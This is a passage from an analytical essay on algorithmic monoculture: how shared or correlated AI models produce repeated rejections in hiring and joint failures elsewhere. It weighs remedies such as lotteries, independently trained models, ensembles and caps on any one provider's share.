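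That study measured models' errors but not their effects on the people who depended on the models. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same hiring company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. One of several hundred models then turned the results into a score for the position, and a score below 0.5 led to a recommendation against the applicant. On average, about 42% of applications scored below 0.5.

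Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The figure would have been about 3% if each application had independently carried the average 42% risk of not being recommended. Among people who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with about one in 6,000 if the risks had been independent. These comparisons are rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for the differences and still found more people with no recommendation than independence would produce, at every number of applications.

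Exactly the same model scored very few of these people at more than one employer. The more likely cause is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, so different models scored the same performance. A lottery at each employer could break this link for applicants near the cut-off, but it wouldn't help those whom every model scored far below it.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations, but real applicants don't apply for that many kinds of job. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions connected to their real applications, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

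For comparison, the team examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated refusals were about as common as they would be if the decisions were independent. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and the team had to treat similar applications as coming from one person.

The pymetrics records cannot show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes, because they contain no separate measure of applicant quality. An applicant rejected by five employers may be unsuited to all five jobs. Lotteries are most useful for applicants the model cannot distinguish, and the study does not count these applicants.

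### Whether fairness calls for a lottery

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is usually not a serious moral wrong, since the applicant can try elsewhere. Applying the same arbitrary rule across a whole sector is more serious because it can shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. Hedden and Raghavan note that the argument applies even if the excluded people don't share a race or sex. They also describe later work in which Creel asks whether excluded people could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative existed. Her preferred alternative is for individual firms to randomize.

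Jain and colleagues make a separate argument that would apply even to a single employer. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed out of fairness. Two patients with equal need have equal claims to one kidney. Simply giving it to one of them ignores the other's claim, whereas a lottery at least gives the loser a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". He thinks someone with a slightly weaker claim should also get a chance, but a smaller one.

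Hedden and Raghavan doubt this last step. Job applicants differ in merit, and fairness may require giving the job to the strongest. They also show that an even lottery can be less fair than no lottery. If two applicants deserved chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job outright to the stronger one would come closer to those chances than a coin flip.

Their example is a good argument against a wide band, but it has little force when a score cannot separate the applicants. An employer with a 61% chance of picking the better of two people has little basis for guaranteeing either of them the job. Uncertainty is a firmer basis for a narrow lottery than the theory of claims, because the argument from uncertainty does not require accepting Broome's view of weaker claims.

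Lotteries can also spread bad luck over time. Suppose that jobs last a year and a shared ranking never changes. The same 50 people from the band would be out of work every year, while with a fresh draw each year, each person in the band would have only a 3.1% chance of being jobless for five years in a row. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would update its ranking as people gain credentials and perform well or badly at work. But people without jobs have no recent performance to show, so updating could widen the gap. Jain and colleagues call this "patterned inequality", where an early success improves a person's chances of the next one.

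### Objections to deciding by chance

Many people dislike letting luck decide something important about them. Chile's school lottery, popularly called the *tómbola*, became a political issue for this reason. A decree in the government gazette (Diario Oficial, 2025) replaced the random procedure for 2026 admissions and quoted the dictionary definition of "random" as depending on chance. According to *¿Fin de la tómbola?* (Poblete, 2025), the new system gives each student a fixed order computed from the student's identity number and the school's code.

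The formula rewards merit no more than the lottery did, and *Cambios al SAE* (2025), from the Chilean think tank Libertad y Desarrollo, called the change cosmetic. The Chilean university UDD (2026) describes a government bill from June 2026 that would let some schools consider academic merit alongside the random system. Critics seem to have objected more to the absence of merit than to the random numbers. A lottery among applicants with nearly equal scores partly addresses that complaint, since merit decides who enters the draw. However, the Chilean dispute does not show how applicants would feel about such a lottery. Jain and colleagues note that some public schools, medical schools and hospitals have used lotteries, including for COVID-19 treatments.

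Another objection is that people deserve reasons for a refusal, and "you lost a draw" hardly sounds like one. An employer can still explain most of the decision by giving the applicant's score, the limits of the band, the number of places and the odds. Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) describes Chilean school admissions in similar stages: objective criteria, legal priorities, and a random order when a school has too many applicants. Such an explanation may be more honest than telling someone who scored 69 that they were less suitable than someone who scored 71. But it will not satisfy a rule that requires a substantive reason for each refusal, and an operator under such a rule may have to use lotteries only for exact ties, or not at all.

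Lotteries also treat like cases differently, as when only one of two identical applicants gets an interview. But both had the same chance, and with one interview left the employer had to choose between them. A fixed cut-off also separates nearly identical people, and another equally accurate model might have reversed the result. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish deliberate, controlled randomness from this uncontrolled arbitrariness.

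The argument for equal chances works only when people compete for something scarce. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must judge each defendant on the evidence and has no fixed number of acquittals to share out. They also reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because human errors often do more harm to people who already face prejudice.

### Draws that an auditor can replay

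An employer could hide favouritism by claiming that the draw was random. To prevent this, it can record each applicant's score, the band, the odds, the random seed and the program version. An auditor who reruns the program with the same seed should get the same winners. The record must include the scores because some models give different answers to the same input. Bommasani and colleagues could test applicants against hundreds of pymetrics models only because those models were deterministic, and a lottery without a recorded seed would make such research much harder.

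A recorded seed does not prove that the employer drew only once, because the employer could have tried seeds until its favourite won and then recorded the last one. The usual remedy is to commit to a seed that nobody knows yet, such as the next number from a public service that publishes random values at fixed times.

If every employer used the same public value, they could end up with the same draw. They can avoid this by putting the value, the applicant's number, the employer's name and the vacancy through a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random. Changing any part of the input gives an unrelated number, so each employer has its own lottery and an auditor can still check all of them. Without the employer and vacancy in the input, each applicant would have the same number everywhere, as students do in New York. Chile's formula includes the school, which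 keeps the draws separate, but no fresh random value, so a student who applied to the same school again under the same formula would get the same number.

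## Training several models from the same data

A lottery near the cut-off does not help a qualified applicant whom a shared model scores far too low. That applicant needs at least one employer whose model gives a higher score. Each employer could use a separately trained model, since equally accurate models often give different results in individual cases. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. The random seed typically sets the starting numbers and the order of the examples, so training twice on the same data with different seeds produces two different models.

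Different models can still make the same mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether one dataset can yield k models that are each accurate but rarely all fail on the same case. They compare these with k models trained on k independent datasets. If each training run has probability q of producing a model that wrongly rejects a given applicant, all k independently trained models reject that applicant with probability qᵏ.

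### Errors from the sample and errors from the seed

A training dataset is a random sample of the records that a developer might have collected, and some samples are misleading about a particular applicant. If nearly every seed produces a model that misjudges the applicant on such a sample, the error is sample-driven, and retraining on the same data hardly helps. If, on a typical sample, some seeds produce a model that judges the applicant correctly and others do not, the error is seed-driven, and retraining with a new seed gives the applicant another chance at a correct decision.

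Suppose q is 10% and five employers each need a model. The table shows the chance that all five reject the applicant.

| Source of the error | One model, copied five times | Five seeds, one dataset | Five seeds, five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-driven: every seed fails on 10% of datasets | 10% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Seed-driven: 10% of seeds fail on every dataset | 10% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

To check whether a model rejected a qualified applicant because of its random seed, a developer can retrain it on the same data with several seeds. If nearly all the resulting models reject that applicant, the cause lies in the data or in something else the runs share.

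### Why stability across samples makes new seeds useful

Cohen and colleagues prove that new seeds help if the training method is replicable. A method is replicable if two teams that draw separate samples from the same population and train with the same seed nearly always get the same result. Let r be the largest chance that their results differ. Under the strict definition, the two models must be identical, which is impossible to guarantee even for some very simple tasks. The proof requires only a weaker version, in which the two models give the same answer on any particular case with probability at least 1 − r.

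A method built to give the same result twice can still produce variety when the seed changes. If the sample hardly affects the answer, errors must come mostly from the seed, and a new seed can avoid those errors.

The proof has three steps. Take q = 0.1, r = 0.01 and five models trained on one sample.

1. For a given applicant, each seed has a usual answer, which it gives on most samples. A seed whose usual answer is wrong fails on at least half of all samples. Since the average failure rate is 10%, at most 20% of seeds can be like this. The general limit is 2q.
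2. On an average sample, at most 1% of seeds depart from their usual answer. So no more than 10% of samples can make over 10% of seeds do so. In general, at most a share √r of samples can make more than a share √r of seeds depart.
3. On all other samples, a new seed fails with probability at most 20% + 10% = 30%. Five independent seeds all fail with probability at most 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

In general, for at least a share 1 − √r of samples,

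P(all k models fail) ≤ (2q + √r)ᵏ

The 0.24% chance of joint failure is an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower. The chance is 10% with one shared model and 0.001% with five models trained on independent datasets. The limit holds for at least 90% of samples, and on the rest all five models might fail together. Averaged over all samples, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 1.3%, because nearly every seed can depart from its usual answer on only about one sample in 80.

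Replicability does not help if the method is usually wrong about the applicant, because it then reliably makes the same mistake. The limit also weakens quickly as q rises. It is 0.7⁵, or 17%, at q = 0.3, and it no longer rules anything out at q = 0.45.

### A qualified group missing from the data

Some errors result from gaps in the sample that no training method can fix. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a qualified group with an unusual career history. The probability that a random dataset of 1,000 records includes nobody from this group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. When that happens, nothing in the data distinguishes these applicants from unqualified applicants who also look unfamiliar, and every model may reject them.

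Each model must be accurate overall, so it can accept only a few kinds of unfamiliar applicant by guesswork without making too many mistakes. Cohen and colleagues show that a small number of such models will, more often than not, all fail to accept the right group. Their proof covers up to nine models if each may err on 5% of cases.

More data is the only remedy. With t times as many records, the chance of missing the group falls to about e⁻ᵗ. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 2,300. These figures assume that the records are a random sample of applicants. An employer that has records only of people it hired, and never hired anyone from the group, would learn nothing about the group from more such records.

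### Splitting the data

A developer can also divide the data into k separate parts and train one model on each. If the records are independent, so are the models' errors on a given applicant, and the chance that all the models fail together falls to qᵏ, where q is now the chance that a model trained on one part makes an error. If there is only enough data for two parts, the employers have to share two models, and the chance of joint failure is q².

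Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting the data usually requires less of it than making the method replicable. Five models trained on separate parts need five times the data of one model. A replicable method's data requirement grows roughly with 1/r² or faster, and 1/r² is 10,000 when r is 0.01. Replicability makes sense mainly for a developer who wants it for another reason, such as letting others reproduce a result.

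When the amount of data is fixed, splitting it between models makes each one less accurate. Suppose a model trained on all the data wrongly rejects an applicant 4% of the time, and one trained on half of it does so 6% of the time. If two employers share the full-data model, both wrongly reject the applicant 4% of the time. If they use separate half-data models whose errors are independent, both do so only 0.36% of the time, but each employer makes 50% more mistakes.

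Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that supports splitting the data between two models. In the worst case, two models trained on half the data each fail together less often than one model trained on all of it fails, and this advantage grows slowly with the amount of data. The theorem assumes that one of the rules the training method can learn is right about every case. If none is, even models trained on separate data may make the same errors.

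Splitting the data can also make matters worse for rare groups. In the earlier example, there is a 0.7% chance that none of the 5,000 records comes from the unusual group. If one example is enough to learn from, a single model trained on all 5,000 records fails the group only in that case. Five models trained on 1,000 records each also all fail together only in that case, so splitting does not reduce joint failure, but it raises each employer's own chance of failing the group from 0.7% to 37%.

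*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that diversity among language models improved their performance. The experiment trained identical copies of a model further on separate parts of a text collection, then on model-written text for ten rounds. The result concerns how well the models predict text over time and does not show how often they all fail on the same case.

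### Starting from the same base model

Most operators take a provider's finished model and at most fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

Cohen and colleagues extend their analysis to operators that start from the same base model. Suppose one in ten base models has a blind spot that makes its fine-tuned versions fail on a particular applicant 90% of the time, while versions of the other nine fail 1% of the time. The average failure rate is 9.9%. If five employers each fine-tune a different, independently trained base model, all five fail about once in 100,000 times. If they share one base model, all five fail 5.9% of the time, because repeating only the fine-tuning rarely removes a blind spot in the base model.

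Experiments suggest that how developers adapt a base model matters too. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share that independent errors would produce. If two models each fail 10% of people, independent errors would overlap for 1%, so if both fail the same 4%, the ratio is 4. On three datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. Models were more alike when the researchers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Both base models, CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text, are now old.

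*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much language models that differ only in their random seed disagree when predicting the next word or character. Larger models disagreed less. By the paper's formula, making a model ten times larger reduces the disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. The errors that all the models share shrink faster, so differences between seeds account for a growing share of the total error even as that total falls.

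Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one model part of the way, made copies, and finished training each copy on the data in a different order. The later they made the copies, the less the finished models disagreed. Operators that fine-tune the same finished model are copying it very late in training, so changing the seed at that stage probably adds little variety. A provider could add more variety by training several models from the start and giving each operator a different one.

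### Voting and acting alone

Much of the research on training several models concerns ensembles, which combine the models' outputs into one answer. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how disagreement helps an ensemble that averages numerical estimates:

error of the average = average error of the members − ambiguity

Errors are squared, and ambiguity is the average squared distance of the models' predictions from their mean. Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes and three models predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The mean prediction is 11, with a squared error of 1. The predictions are 3, 0 and 3 minutes from that mean, so the ambiguity is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. Subtracting the ambiguity from the average squared error gives the squared error of the mean prediction, 7 − 6 = 1.

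Disagreement between the models is subtracted from the error only if someone averages their predictions. If three delivery companies each use one of the models, their customers get estimates with an average squared error of 7, however much the models disagree. Similarly, for yes-or-no decisions, five models with independent 10% error rates are wrong in only 0.9% of cases if they decide by majority vote, but five employers that each use one of them still make mistakes in 10% of cases. The only benefit to someone who applies to all five is that the models are rarely all wrong at once.

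A market is closer to an ensemble because it combines the orders of separate traders. If some agents value a stock too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel in the price, even though each operator acts alone.

Recent gains from ensembles of language models likewise depend on pooling. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on the same 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) with different random seeds and averaged their predictions. They estimated that adding ever more models would reduce the loss (prediction error) to 3.34, whereas making a single model ever larger would reduce it only to 3.43. An operator that ran only one of the ensemble's models would get none of this gain.

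Kim and colleagues reduced the ensemble's limit further, to 3.27, by letting each member fit its training data more closely than is best for a model used alone. They also trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. Using the small model would save a provider money, but if every operator used it, they would all share one model again.

### Rewarding models for disagreeing

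Since disagreement helps an ensemble, developers have tried rewarding it during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four such rewards, mostly on image classification. The rewards improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Of 134 ensembles of large networks, the rewards made 61% worse and had no clear effect on 29%. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the strongest reward lowered an ensemble's accuracy from 71.49% to 70.16%.

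Rewarding disagreement can make large networks worse because the reward applies to correct answers as well as errors. Large networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence, and when they already agree on the right answer, they can disagree more only if at least one gets worse. Small networks make more mistakes, so increasing their disagreement can help more. Abe and colleagues found that most of the images on which the reward increased disagreement were ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly.

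Later work has not found a general solution. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes "learner collusion", in which models trained together become more diverse in ways that don't improve their results on new cases. It also reports that training each model on a random resample of the data often harms large networks. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One* (2026) reports similar problems with image generators. Varying the models' initial values more widely increased diversity slightly but did not improve the ensemble, and models trained on different subsets of the data were worse than those trained on all of it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general problem of encouraging diversity as "still quite open".

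These experiments evaluated the models' combined output, so they do not show whether rewarding disagreement would reduce joint failure among separate operators. It could do so even if it made the vote less accurate. But separate operators have no vote to compensate for any accuracy their individual models lose. A reward that penalises only shared errors would be more suitable, and Cohen and colleagues list such training methods as future work.

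### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a computer runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written separately by students at two universities. Each program was part of a simulated anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The programs had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

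In a million further tests, 23 of the 27 programs gave the right result more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would have been expected if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program, and the shared faults they examined involved students from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults. They thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

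*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for the first explanation, building on work by Eckhardt and Lee. The chance that two programs both fail is the product of their average failure rates, plus the covariance of their failure rates across inputs. Suppose two programs each fail on 41% of the hardest tenth of inputs and on 1% of the rest. Each fails 5% of the time overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of inputs. In fact both fail on 1.7%, even if the programmers worked independently.

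The covariance can also be negative, when the inputs that are hard for one program are easy for the other. With the same failure rates, both programs then fail on only 0.09% of inputs, fewer than if they failed independently. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can achieve this in principle.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agent software, model and programming language varied, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

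Groups of three programs that voted still did better than single programs, failing on an average of 131 inputs rather than 387. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very unreliable program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct third. Separate operators would not have voting to protect them from an unreliable program.

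Asking one model for several programs gives less protection than using several models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models make several random attempts at each of 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Prompting for unconventional or creative solutions had almost no effect on whether the programs failed the same tests.

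## Requiring operators to use different models

In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, programs from different models failed together less often than programs from one model, but their failures were still far from independent. A regulator, industry body or platform could try to get this benefit by requiring operators to use different models instead of letting each choose its own.

### Forms the requirement could take

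A cap limits the share of operators, or of business, that may depend on one provider. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) suggests that regulators require variety in the training data, model designs or retraining schedules of the most important financial institutions. The institutions could report a "model diversity ratio", comparable to the limits on how much of a portfolio may sit in one asset. The paper also warns that measuring correlation in real time requires access to models' proprietary internals, and that a very detailed mandate could make firms more alike by narrowing the range of algorithms they may use.

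A cap does not determine which operators must switch providers. Under assignment, a regulator or platform decides who uses which provider, perhaps by lottery. A lottery spreads many small operators fairly evenly, but it can give a few large ones the same provider. If three big banks each draw one of four providers at random, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all three get the same one, so it would be safer to choose providers for the largest operators without a lottery.

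Operators could also keep a second provider in reserve. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions may depend on so few model and cloud providers that one of them becomes a single point of failure. A reserve helps when a fault, such as an outage, is visible and lasts long enough for operators to switch. Similarly, the corn epidemic of 1970 ended quickly because seed companies had other seed in stock. A reserve does little about a crash that is over in minutes, or about a screening model that rejects good applicants without anyone noticing. And if most operators choose the same backup, they will move to it together.

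A platform can leave the operators' models alone and change what their agents see. An anonymous proposal on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where inventors publish ideas, describes such a scheme for platforms that recommend products to AI agents. The *Monoculture-Resistant Diversity Enforcement System for Agent-Facing Recommendation Platforms* would work roughly as follows:

1. The platform identifies the provider behind each agent, from its registration or from patterns in its behaviour.
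2. For each product, it counts how much of the demand comes from each provider's agents and turns the counts into a monoculture index.
3. If demand for a product is too concentrated, the platform lowers the product's rank for agents from the over-represented provider, or raises it for others.
4. If it detects herding, it also staggers the delivery of its rankings and adds small random changes to them.

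The platform may also predict which products another provider's agents would have ranked highly and insert them in the middle of the list. Suppose 80 of the last 100 orders for a kettle came from agents on one provider. The next agent from that provider would see the kettle further down the list. This should divert agents that favour the top of a list, but an agent that scores every product separately might still order the same kettle. The scheme can also be unfair, since a buyer may miss the best kettle because of what strangers with the same provider bought.

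All of these schemes sort agents by provider, so they work only to the extent that models from different providers fail differently.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make the same mistakes, using data on more than 350 models. The data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the AI platform Hugging Face, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, random choices would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, against 12.7% for random choices.

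The provider explained only a little of this. On Helm, two models from the same company matched 2.2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matching 13.5 points more often than two average models. (Ross and colleagues found something similar in their market, where two strong models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company.) On Hugging Face, where the models are openly available and many are variants of one another, accuracy had the smaller effect. The same difference in accuracy added 5.0 points, while a shared company added 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6.

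Models from different companies can also be closely related. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Models that tend to choose the same wrong answer can still fail on different questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If 15 operators all used the best model, they would all fail on 9.5% of the questions. Using the 15 different models would reduce that to 1.6%, although most of the operators would have a less accurate model.

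In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers ranked real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If they all used one model, every employer would reject the same 75% of applicants. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

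In this simulation, employers that used different models from a single company excluded only somewhat more people than employers that chose models from all companies. So most of the gain came from using different models, and requiring different providers would have added little.

Variety also had drawbacks in the simulation when each employer had one job to fill. Applicants were more likely to get an employer they preferred if all employers used the same model, because the strongest applicants received several offers and could choose. Variety also increased the advantage of people who could apply widely. When rankings were fully random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who sent one, compared with about twice as likely under a single shared model.

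### Correlation in forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of agents, three models with that correlation are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models.

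That correlation is high partly because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error therefore includes the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters' estimates vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The variance of each forecaster's error is 0.25 from the outcome plus 0.01 from the forecast, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though their forecasts are uncorrelated. It is more telling that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

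Zhang likewise found an error correlation of 0.96 among the three models that made daily stock recommendations. When all three recommend buying, they are either all right or all wrong, so near-unanimous recommendations produce a correlation close to 1 whatever the reason for the agreement.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of one model with different models. Agents bet on which of two answers to a trick question was true. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an error correlation of 0.70, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and adding more copies, up to 40, did not help.

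Across four small model families, the correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents. Easier changes to copies of a single model brought the correlation nearly as low. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Running the copies at a wide range of temperatures lowered it to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points.

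Much of the similarity between copies came from preference optimization, a late stage of training that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one openly documented model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. It also made the larger version ten points more accurate, so providers have little reason to skip it.

Numerical estimates show a similar gap between copies of one model and different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, on rough-estimate problems, the correlation was 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. At that lower correlation, thirty different models would count as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

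### What a cap can achieve

These figures make it possible to estimate what a cap would do. Saurabh Kohli, whose simulation of provider diversity in wealth management comes in the next section, reports that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, and that three providers had 88% of companies' spending on models in an earlier survey. The chance that two randomly chosen users have the same provider is the sum of the squares of the providers' shares, which is 66% for chatbots and about 28% for company spending.

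If H is that chance, the average correlation between two agents is

ρ = H × ρ(same model) + (1 − H) × ρ(different models)

The table uses Begin and colleagues' correlations of 0.68 and 0.40 and assumes that each provider offers one model. The last column shows what the same concentration would allow if different models' errors were independent.

| How operators divide among providers | H | Average ρ | Most effective agents possible | If different models were independent |
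|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider for all | 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Like chatbot usage | 0.66 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Like company spending | 0.28 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Ten providers, 10% each | 0.10 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 15 |
| A different model for every operator | 0 | 0.40 | 2.5 | no limit |

If operators were divided the way company spending is, even a very strict cap of 10% would raise the effective number of agents only from 2.1 to 2.3. No cap could raise it above 2.5, because different models are correlated with each other. These values come from small models answering trick questions and would differ elsewhere, but the gains from a cap level off whenever different models remain substantially correlated.

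The table applies to harms that depend on a total, such as the number of shares sold. Using different models helps more when an applicant needs only one acceptance, as the Colombian law test and the hiring simulation suggest.

### Hard questions and shared flaws

Models that share no flaw can still fail together on hard questions, just as independently written programs can. The two programs in the previous section each failed on 41% of the hardest inputs and 1% of the rest, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.3. Raw correlation therefore overstates how much models share defects.

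*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then checks whether two models agree more than those estimates predict. Once the method allowed questions to differ in difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

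*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found the same on a larger collection of 395 models and 27,842 questions. Before adjustment for difficulty, the median dependence between two models was 0.498, where 0 is the overlap expected from their failure rates alone. After adjustment, the median correlation was −0.018. These are different measures, so the drop does not show exactly how much difficulty explains. Only about 4% of possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared.

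Zinner also grouped models by which ones failed together and compared the groups with the models' vendors. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, the score was 0.012. A second test, of ten models on 1,500 new questions, gave −0.071, though a small positive dependence between models from different families remained after the adjustment. Zinner cautions that the results do not prove that the vendor is irrelevant, but they give little support to a rule that counts vendors.

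Some apparent joint failures are evaluation errors. *CO · FAILURE* (2026) initially reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. A later audit traced all 17 cases to errors in the evaluation, 16 of them in grading. After the audit, there were no questions that all 67 models had failed.

Adjusting for difficulty can hide shared flaws, because researchers usually infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If nearly every model accepts the same false headline, the method will classify the headline as a hard question and attribute the shared error to difficulty. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provides an example from language models that grade other models' answers. The largest shared component of the graders' errors had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of graders that were wrong on an item. The paper interprets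 this component as difficulty, but a flaw common to most of the graders would produce the same pattern.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training 40 models of one type, random forests, to predict people's incomes. When the researchers analysed only these 40, the models seemed independent, because the questions they all got wrong just looked hard. Adding other types of model that could answer some of those questions revealed the similarity among the random forests. OpenAI's models on the Helm leaderboard showed the same pattern. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of question difficulty can explain away any correlation.

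They conclude that the Helm data cannot show whether its models share flaws. The Hugging Face data are clearer, with the models forming two clusters. These tended to follow who had built the models and what they were built from, and matched neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects.

The objection shows that a high raw correlation does not prove the models share a defect that changing providers would remove. But the failures still happen together, so the raw correlation is the right one for measuring harm. An applicant whose unusual résumé confuses every model gets no interview, whether the cause is a shared flaw or a hard case. Similarly, a market has to absorb everything the agents sell, whatever the reason.

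The adjusted correlation helps in choosing a remedy. A value near zero partly favors using different models, because it would mean that among equally difficult cases, one model's failure does little to predict another's. Suppose five operators face the hardest tenth of inputs from the earlier example, where each model fails 41% of the time. Five different models would all fail on 0.41⁵, or 1.2%, of those inputs, which is about 0.1% of all inputs. Five identical copies that always give the same answer would all fail on 5% of all inputs. But where nearly every model is certain to fail, using different providers won't help, and operators need better information or a person to check the case.

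Zinner's experiments suggest that changing models can also do more than changing sources to keep models from failing together. Zinner had predicted the opposite, but replacing one of the models worked better in two tests. Variety gave much less protection when the models received strongly conflicting instructions, which made joint failure 4.3 times as common.

### Choosing models by measured difference

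Requiring a different brand can reduce correlation without reducing joint failure by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true, reading the judgments from the models' internal activity. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

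p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

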